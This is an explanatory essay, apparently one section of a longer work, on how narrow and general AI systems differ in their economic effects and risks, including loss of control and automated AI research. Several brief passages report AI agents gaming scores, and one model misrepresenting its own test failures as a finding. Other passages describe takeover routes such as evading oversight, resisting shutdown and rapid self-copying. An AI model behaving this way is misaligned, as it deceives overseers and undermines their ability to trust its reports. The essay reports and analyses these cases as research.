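A narrow system can also do a lot of good. Before AlphaFold, finding a protein's structure often took months or years of laboratory work. Google DeepMind and its partners have published predictions for more than 200 million proteins in a free database, and the company counted over three million users in more than 190 countries by late 2025.

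In 2025, the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. Some of this difference may exist because productive scientists tend to adopt new tools early. Still, the number of structures submitted measures scientific output, which is closer to societal impact than accuracy on a test.

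A single AlphaFold prediction can save years of work, but turning it into something useful also takes other tools and people. In *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2023) used a predicted structure to look for a molecule that blocks CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. They found a promising one within 30 days, after making only seven compounds, though most promising molecules never become medicines. They also needed other AI programs to choose the target and propose molecules, and chemists to make and test them.

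AlphaFold had wide effects because scientists in many fields already had the other skills and equipment they needed, but often lacked protein structures. This suggests asking how many activities depend on a system's output, which is separate from how many tasks the system can do. A program that does one thing can have a broad impact if the lack of its output has been holding up work in many places.

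### When people supply the missing generality

In all of these cases, people chose the goals and did whatever the system could not. This might seem to show that general intelligence is still what matters, with people supplying it.

The trouble with this conclusion is that people already had general intelligence before the system arrived. Billions of people can plan, order supplies and change their minds when something goes wrong. A new system adds a skill they lacked, so a forecaster can learn more by asking which step has been stopping people and whether the system can do it. Working out protein structures was such a step for many biologists, but designing a more toxic molecule was probably not one for makers of chemical weapons, if von Csefalvay is right.

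Narrow capability is a useful predictor of misuse when enough people have the motive and the other means to cause harm, as in hacking, where criminals already know how to choose victims and collect ransoms. It can also help predict accidents, though the flash crash suggests that a system's permissions may matter more than its skill.

Loss of control is different because people would be trying to stop the system, so they wouldn't willingly supply the abilities it lacked. The system would need to have those abilities itself or deceive people into supplying them. Transformer accepts that loss of control depends on AGI. Bengio and colleagues don't say that AGI is required, but they think a system would need a range of advanced abilities, including long-term planning, evading oversight and preventing people from shutting it down.

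### Prepotent AI

Andrew Critch and David Krueger, two AI researchers, argue that even loss of control might not require general intelligence. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, introduce the term "prepotent AI" for a technology that meets two conditions:

- Its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
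- No group of people could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group agreed to try.

The definition refers only to a system's effects, so the system need not be conscious, have goals or be better than people at most tasks. The effects need not be harmful either, although Critch and Krueger think most unstoppable changes to the planet would kill us, because people can survive only within a narrow range of temperature, air quality and other conditions.

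None of the systems in the earlier cases was prepotent, because people could stop each of them. An exchange stopped the flash crash with a five-second pause, and a company could switch off its recommender system at any time. The company may not be willing to, but the definition concerns only what people could do if they agreed.

Critch and Krueger contrast prepotence with superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. They think a system could be unstoppable with far fewer abilities, and suggest that any one of three might be enough. One is technological autonomy, meaning the ability to do science and engineering better than all the world's experts together. Another is the ability to copy itself and consume resources too quickly for people to intervene. The last is social acumen, meaning enough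 skill at manipulation to persuade whole nations to give up control of their resources.

One analogy for rapid copying is a virus that kills a much larger animal. The virus is not more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense. It only has to solve a problem in one domain, overcoming or avoiding the immune system, and the animal dies as a side effect of the virus copying itself.

The analogy shows that, in principle, something without general intelligence can destroy something that has it. The other two abilities are less clearly narrow. A system that could outperform all the world's scientists and engineers would need to be good at a huge variety of tasks, and one that could manipulate nations would need some understanding of politics, culture and individual people. Critch and Krueger may be right that neither requires every human ability, but both seem to require a wide range of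 them.

Rapid self-copying is the most plausible way a narrow system could cause loss of control. Such a program would still depend on chips and electricity that people provide, and security staff, internet companies and governments could change tactics to stop it as it spread. Unless it moved too fast for them to respond, it would probably need several different skills to overcome them all.

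## Economic effects: how much depends on the breadth of tasks automated

AlphaFold and the program involved in the flash crash each did one task, and people or other machines did the rest. Most paid work combines many different tasks, so AI's effect on the economy depends partly on how many of those tasks it can take over.

### The task model of work

Economists usually study automation by dividing work into tasks and asking whether people or machines do each one. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) credits this approach to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo and describes two opposing effects. Machines displace workers by taking over existing tasks, but technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Demand for labour rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

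The model gives a simple rule for productivity:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saved on them

The productivity gain from AI is roughly the share of tasks it affects, weighted by cost, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI cuts costs by 30% on tasks that make up 10% of total costs, productivity rises by about 3%. This rule is a version of Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result that works best for small changes.

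Acemoglu applied the rule to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that about 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years, and that the average saving would be about 14% of their cost. Multiplying these gives a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. He reduced this to 0.53% to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) includes both figures in a survey of estimates and notes that the results vary widely.

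Acemoglu based his estimate of savings on experiments with early chatbots, and later estimates are higher. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, while his was less than 0.1. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeated the calculation using experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It multiplied a 19.9% share of tasks by a 175.1% productivity effect and a 57% labour share of costs, which gives a gain of about 20% over ten years.

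That is thirty times Acemoglu's figure, but much of the difference comes from the arithmetic. The newer calculation omits his allowance for tasks that aren't worth automating. It also uses a productivity increase where the rule requires a cost saving. A 175% increase in productivity reduces the time spent on each task by about 64%. With both corrections, the gain would be about 1.7%, two and a half times Acemoglu's estimate.

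The allowance matters because AI may be able to do a task long before it is cheap enough to use. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots or language models can do about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time. Robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, though mostly in limited settings, but they cost less than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at past rates, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

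### When every step has to be done

The simple rule adds up savings one task at a time, so the last task to be automated is worth no more than the first. This understates the value of breadth when a process has several steps and all of them must be done. In that case:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that machines take over, measured by how long it used to take people, and k is how many times faster the machines are. People still spend 1 − s of the original time, and the machines spend s/k of it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

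| Share automated (s) | Machine 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

When already fast machines do half the work, making them a hundred times faster barely speeds up the whole process. Using even the slowest machine for 90% of the work instead of half nearly triples the overall speed-up. Once machines do everything, the speed of the process depends entirely on theirs. Greater skill therefore adds little until a system covers nearly the whole process, and then it adds a lot.

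A system may fail to cover a step because the step is a different kind of task, such as negotiating with a client, or because it is a familiar kind that is too difficult, such as fixing an unusually obscure bug. Greater generality would solve the first problem, and greater capability would solve the second. A forecaster who wants to know s has to test for both.

Economic effects also depend on how the automated tasks are spread across jobs. Suppose two jobs take equal amounts of time. One system automates half the tasks in each, which roughly doubles the speed of both but leaves people working in both. Another automates every task in the first job and none in the second. Both systems affect the same share of tasks, so they have the same productivity gain under the simple rule, but only the second eliminates a job.

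So far, AI progress looks more like the first case. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found gradual improvement across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of them. If that continues, then for a long period AI will do some of the steps in most office jobs and the gains will be modest.

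Nobody knows how long that period will last, because nobody knows how much work has to stay with people. The maximum speed-up is fivefold if a fifth of the work must stay with them, and tenfold if a tenth must. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that existing estimates come from studies of how people currently spend their time. An employee may spend a fifth of the week in meetings, but that doesn't prove the work requires them.

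### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. For example, a country with too few electricians would still have unwired houses even if it had unlimited software.

Their historical calculation is some of the best evidence that breadth matters. They calculated that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines had still improved as they actually did at the tasks already automated, essentially none of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023 would have occurred. Better machines raised living standards mainly because businesses kept finding more tasks for them.

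The exact numbers are shaky because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks businesses had automated in each period. In their first draft, they estimated that machines' productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's. In a later draft, they lowered this to 3 points but kept their main conclusions.

Weak links also limit the gains from incomplete automation. In the first draft's forecast, AI gradually automates both production and research, yet output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19% higher in 2060. For the first 75 years, the forecast hardly depends on whether machines eventually take over every task, even though one version ends in infinite income and another in permanently slow growth.

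Other economists expect the remaining tasks to be automated sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation spreads quickly enough. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, growth reaches 20% a year or more in many models where AI can do every task. Most of these economists agree that complete automation would transform the economy, but they disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

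### From code to finished software

Software is a good place to look for weak links, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

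| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and his co-authors think people became the bottleneck, because they still had to review the code and decide when to publish it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows. An elasticity below 1 means more of one is a poor replacement for the other.

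A simplified version of their model shows how severe this is. Suppose a process has two equally important steps. AI multiplies output at the first step by x, while the amount of human work at the second stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.25:

final output = ((x⁻³ + 1) / 2)^(−1/3)

Final output rises by 24% if x is 2.8 and by 26% if x is infinite. Amdahl's law would allow output to double, because it assumes that people can shift the time they save to the remaining step. In practice, the person who reviews the code may not be the one who saved time writing it.

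Even the 30% may overstate the benefit to the public. More new apps appeared across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. A growing share of apps found almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the extra apps were poor or people take time to discover good ones. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

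A company that measures output at a middle stage can easily overestimate its gains. Suppose it orders its programmers to double their output with AI, and pull requests double with no rise in the share that the company later reverses. The extra code is then probably not much worse, but the company may still not release much more finished software. On GitHub, most of the gain in lines of code had disappeared by the pull-request stage, and the remaining gain shrank from 2.5 times to 1.3 times before release. Programmers who know that management is counting pull requests can also split their work into smaller ones.

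### Tests of whole jobs

Ordinary benchmarks mostly test single steps. OpenAI's GDPval instead tests AI on pieces of work, such as reports and spreadsheets, from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index goes further by using complete freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 of them in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, which took professionals over 6,000 hours in total. An AI succeeds only if human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

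The same model can do very well on GDPval and very badly on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on about 71% of GDPval tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, it completed 2.5% of projects. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas an average Remote Labor Index project takes a professional 25 hours and involves several programs and many decisions, so a small gap at any stage can spoil the result.

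Scores on the harder test have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). OpenAI has no equally recent figure for GDPval because it gave none for Astra, the news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026.

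In the July tests, longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. Models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. The kind of work mattered more than its length, as one would expect if the main obstacle were gaps in the range of tasks AI can do.

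Freelancers have to deal with clients who change their minds, ask for revisions and expect someone to take responsibility, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, and concluded that the tasks in all three are too self-contained to show whether AI could automate an occupation.

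Epoch AI tried a more realistic test on its own staff's work, including planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for a human employee, but a manager would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of those newer models met the standard either, although they had the highest general scores on Epoch's index.

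Hong and her colleagues suggest that this is why economic effects lag behind test scores. Work that is 65% right still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. Once the quality is high enough, a company can hand over the whole task at once. Epoch has already handed over simple charts, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time.

### Broad automation or research

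If breadth matters so much, AI's greatest economic value might come from doing ordinary work across the economy rather than from scientific discoveries. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a response to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who have all stressed AI's benefits for research.

Erdil and Barnett start with past growth in US output per hour, which averaged about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Government statistics attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development (R&D). Public research may have contributed about as much, which would bring the total to around 0.4 points, or 20% of the growth. About half the growth came from giving each worker more equipment and buildings. The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour.

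They add that research is itself a broad job. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that a government survey lists for medical scientists. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials and examining tissue samples. They therefore expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers.

A serious objection to the 20% figure is that it leaves out research's contribution to growth in equipment. Businesses keep investing partly because research keeps producing better things to buy. In standard growth models, a country that only accumulates more of the same machines eventually stops getting richer. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, research accounts for half of the growth in total factor productivity. If research also accounts for half of the growth in equipment, its overall share rises from about 20% to nearly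 50%.

Research can also do good that output statistics largely miss. A cure for a common cancer would be an enormous benefit even if it barely changed output per hour. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating research alone would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, and they see some chance of a faster acceleration if AI automates AI research.

Recent results give mixed support to their prediction about the order of events. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. In the same month, it failed to meet Epoch's standard for office work. Theoretical physics and mathematics consist almost entirely of reasoning, so AI can do nearly every step, whereas a medical scientist's job still includes laboratory work. Amdahl's law therefore explains why AI has transformed some kinds of research before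 many less prestigious jobs, without implying that research in general will be transformed first.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, objects to the emphasis on breadth for a different reason. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can profit most from the best models, such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. When they introduced their benchmark, which covers 11 of these fields, the best model scored only 12%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, because many tasks are not valuable enough to justify an expensive model.

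They may be right about early revenue. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per word as Opus 5.5, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and businesses will pay that only where better work is worth the extra cost. But revenue doesn't measure what society gains or loses. A cheap model that did most of the work in call centres might earn its developer little and still put millions of people out of a job.

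### AGI and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even a very broad system would have no immediate effect on the economy. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was obvious when it worked and changed the world at once. In their view, AGI would be neither obvious nor immediate, because a technology has to pass through several stages first. *AI as Normal Technology* lists these as invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is an innovation. People then try the product, and eventually they reorganise their work around it.

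The later stages are slow because businesses have to build useful products, train staff and change how they operate, and governments have to write new laws. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was important because it lasted so long. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that the weakest sector will hold back long-term growth, much as Jones and Tonetti do.

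They argue that the same system will become useful at very different times in different industries, since each needs its own products and safeguards. Some limits have nothing to do with ability. For example, an AI could not fully replace medical researchers unless society allowed it to run large experiments on people, and they think society shouldn't. Workers will also move to tasks that AI hasn't taken over, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" will keep changing.

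Data from 2026 fit part of this account. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It puts the benefit to American consumers, beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year, a little over half a percent of US output.

Businesses have seen much less benefit. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, covers an analysis by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company. Among 493 large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms, neither profit margins nor inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had risen. AI may still have had an effect, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers and other problems may have hidden a gain. But AI probably hasn't yet transformed how most of these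 companies work.

Employment shows some signs of change. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. Companies may find AI a more flattering explanation than falling sales, and the number is small in a country with around 160 million workers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that demand on the freelance site Upwork has shifted between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. AI seems to be creating new tasks there as well as eliminating old ones.

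Narayanan and Kapoor would expect fast personal adoption and flat company results if people had started using AI but organisations had not yet adapted to it. The speed of personal adoption is still a reason not to compare AI too closely with electricity, which households and factories could not use until they had wiring.

### Why general systems might spread faster

A general system could shorten the later stages too, because it can do some of the adapting itself. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the machinery, but a language model takes instructions in ordinary language and can use software designed for people. In the Remote Labor Index tests, the models worked on a normal computer desktop with more than 30 professional programs, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. If one system can learn to use the products a business already has, the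 business doesn't need a new product for every task. The system can also write software to connect the existing products.

Improvements also spread more easily. A company that already uses Claude can switch to a new model in an afternoon, without the installation that a better machine required in 1920. Between July and November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3%, and any business set up for it could benefit almost immediately.

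So far, though, AI adapts to a workplace less well than a new employee does. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly played a complex board game and showed little evidence of learning from experience. A new employee usually stops repeating a mistake within a few weeks, but a model may need someone to write down every local rule, which is the kind of slow work Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Making a system more general also doesn't settle who is legally responsible for its mistakes.

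*AI is not normal technology* makes a different objection to their argument, that gradual early effects don't show that later effects will be gradual. Amdahl's law gives a reason. A business in which AI goes from doing 10% of the work to doing 50% becomes less than twice as fast, but going from 50% to 90% could then make it more than four times as fast. So flat profits in 2026 are consistent both with slow diffusion and with systems that still lack a few essential skills.

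In fields where AI can do nearly every step, the first of the two explanations, missing skills, implies that output should rise soon after AI can do the last steps. If diffusion is the main obstacle instead, output should lag for years, even after AI can do the whole job. Software is the closest existing case, and app use has not increased, which suggests that the difficulty of writing programs was not the only thing limiting it.

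## Specialists in combination and the automation of AI research

A system that does only one job can change many industries if that job is building better AI. Several narrow systems can also cover a wide range of tasks if they work together well. In both cases, AI could have effects on society that people usually associate with general intelligence, even if no single system has it.

### The research feedback loop

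Skill at AI research could spread to every other field because better training methods help models learn almost anything. The process would form a loop:

1. Researchers use an AI system to write code, run experiments and suggest better ways to train models.
2. The company uses the best ideas to train its next model, which improves at many things, including biology, hacking and AI research.
3. The new model speeds up research, so the model after it arrives sooner or is a bigger advance.

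The strength of the loop depends on how much each advance contributes to the next. If each advance leads to another half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches 2, so the loop doubles the original advance and then fades. If each advance leads to one at least as large, progress continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips.

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) gave an early account of this loop. He imagined AI that could do essentially everything people do to advance science and technology, which he called a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" (PASTA). Computers already helped with research, but people remained the bottleneck because their numbers grow slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to make more, so the supply of researchers would grow along with the supply of ideas.

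Holden Karnofsky thought a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" (PASTA) could transform the world without AGI. PASTA could be a collection of systems, some trained to write papers and others to check them for errors or originality, with "manager" AIs allocating the work.

However, PASTA is narrow only in its purpose. Science and technology include laboratory work, engineering and manufacturing, so automating all of this work would take a very wide range of skills. AI research is a better candidate for a narrow field with broad effects, because people do almost all of it on computers.

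### How narrow AI research is

AI researchers write code, run experiments, choose questions and judge results. AI systems are much better at coding and running experiments than at choosing and judging.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports the company's claim that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. But OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than such measures of activity. Its staff still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. The company aims to have a more capable automated researcher by March 2028.

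Even for coding, the model with the higher general score can be the weaker one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on Epoch's general index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Astra scored 164, three points below Fable 5.1. If coding were the main limit on AI research, Fable 5.1 would be more useful despite its lower general score.

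Agents can do much more than write code when they can test whether an idea works. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received scores on several benchmarks. It then posted the result to a shared forum and tried again.

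The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A rise from 40% to 70% therefore closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which gives higher scores to methods that improve consistently across benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40%, and a method that made no improvement on one of the benchmarks would score zero.

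The agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. None of the winning methods significantly lowered the models' scores for knowledge, maths or following instructions, but this check could miss a fall of about ten percentage points, and scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of work. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

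This comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea, so they seem not to need people to suggest a direction for this kind of problem. The agents also cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers received.

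The experiment also included a small version of the feedback loop. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8, a model with a slightly higher general score. The improved model scored 65% on a test of behaviour, close to the 72% that the finished Opus 4.8 scored after Anthropic's full training. The loop was incomplete because Sonnet 5 improved the model's behaviour but did not make it more capable.

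In all these cases, people had already done an important part of the research by choosing the problems and building the tests. Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, in most cases by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but it would be harder to catch in research on a question without a clear test.

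*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures judgement about what to study by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs on which a researcher was confident and the scores were far apart. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing.

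Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing on the test, though both were among the best models on general tests of multi-step tasks. A general score may therefore be a poor guide to research judgement. But each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the results can't be used to rank the models reliably. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. Fable 5 already scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

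TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. Models may also be better at smaller choices. In an Anthropic study of real research sessions, described in the personal blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, judges preferred the next step proposed by Claude Mythos to the human researcher's in 60% of cases. Picking the next experiment in a project is easier to learn than picking the project, because the results arrive sooner.

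Judging results is another weakness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which the model had to make a program run faster. It ran about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. Outside testers gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers attributed its failure to find the fifth partly to poor judgement of its own ideas and overconfident conclusions.

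AI research is therefore only partly a narrow task. People still do the choosing and judging, and by Amdahl's law this limits the speed-up, however fast agents write code. The limit might be even lower in practice, because people have more results to judge when agents run more experiments.

### Looking for acceleration with a general index

If AI were already making AI research much faster, models should be improving faster than before. Anthropic looked for this in April 2026, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It plotted its best models' general scores by release date, then fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The measure is:

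slope ratio = recent rise in score per year / earlier rise in score per year

A ratio of 1 means there has been no acceleration, and 2 means the score is rising twice as fast. The ratio for the period leading up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI as a warning sign of the feedback loop. But the company concluded that AI had not caused a doubling, for several reasons:

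- Staff responsible for the main advances said that AI had given them no significant help. Anthropic did not publish details of those advances, so outsiders cannot easily check this.
- The rise reflects research done before Mythos Preview existed. It cannot show how much that model will speed up later research.
- In a survey, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but progress also depends on having enough computing power to test ideas. Anthropic thinks productivity would have to rise by roughly ten times as much to double the pace.
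- Staff initially credited the model with several major discoveries, but its contributions looked smaller after further investigation.

The productivity estimates give a rough idea of how weak the loop was. Suppose the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' productivity, and a fortyfold gain in productivity would double it. A fourfold gain would then raise the pace by about 30%. This estimate is only as reliable as the survey, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

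The slope ratio is also uncertain, because it depends on only a few models and Mythos Preview's score is imprecise. Lewis's objection that capability has no natural scale applies here as well, because stretching the top of the scale would make progress look faster. Anthropic therefore considers the index more useful for ruling out acceleration than for proving that AI caused it.

A general index can reveal the effects of a narrow skill like AI research, because better research should improve models in many fields at once. But the warning comes late, since the score changes only after a company has built the improved model. Tests of research skill could give an earlier warning, but Mythos Preview had already passed nearly all of Anthropic's, and the company relied mainly on its employees' experience instead. One of 18 employees surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level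 researcher or engineer.

Anthropic also thought it unlikely that narrow skills could double the pace without AI replacing most researchers. Companies already devote many talented people and a great deal of computing power to improving their models. To make a dramatic difference, AI would need to be broad enough to replace many senior researchers or extremely skilled at the most important parts of the work. Anthropic expects that its staff would notice such skill.

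Models have improved since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, the first of its released models to do so. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level.

### Networks of specialised agents

General ability might also come from a group of systems. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that it may first appear in networks of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs. They call this "patchwork AGI". Eric Drexler had earlier described advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent.

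For example, a company might want a financial report that is too difficult for any one of its agents. One agent could plan the report and have a second find company filings. A third could extract the figures, and a programming agent could analyse them. Businesses would have a reason to build such networks if a powerful general model cost too much to use for every small task.

Two specialists can do far more together than apart. A chemistry specialist like Agent B and a computing specialist could cover both fields, but only if they coordinated well. In Armstrong's example, a bad combination was weaker than either specialist alone.

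A single mind coordinates its own work automatically, but a network of specialists needs someone or something to divide up the job, find a suitable agent for each part, pass on the relevant information, and notice when the parts don't fit together or an agent has made a mistake. A manager that can do this for any job needs to know a little about many fields, so the network may still depend on one fairly general system.

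A market could reduce this need, much as it lets companies buy parts from suppliers whose work they don't fully understand. Prices and reputations would help each agent decide which others to use. Tomašev and colleagues propose controlled markets of this kind, with audits and human oversight, partly because testing each agent alone could miss abilities that only the network has.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that communication helps. When they removed the forum from their experiment on flattery, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. But they compared only one run with another, so the difference may be partly luck.

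Larger teams have also done well. Chen and colleagues had 12 agents spend a week on each of two much bigger models, and these teams reduced all ten failures at once. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had nine Claude agents search in parallel for a training method that would match training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap in a total of 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

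These successes are weaker evidence for patchwork AGI than they might seem. The agents in each team were copies of models that were already broadly capable, so the results show the benefit of using many agents more than the benefit of combining different specialists. Coordination was also unusually easy because a score showed whether each idea worked, so the agents didn't have to trust one another's judgement. Many real jobs have no such score, so one specialist's mistake could mislead all the others.

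### Whether AI should specialise

Some researchers think AI's future lies with specialists. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even people are not truly general. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player in history, but ordinary chess software easily beats him. On this view, people seem general only because we judge ourselves by the tasks we evolved to do or can learn.

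The group, which includes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that a system with limited resources will do better at one task if it doesn't have to spend them on others. An AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry should therefore find it hard to match AlphaFold at predicting protein structures. The group also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method is best for every problem. When a job needs several skills, engineers can combine specialist systems and design how they work together.

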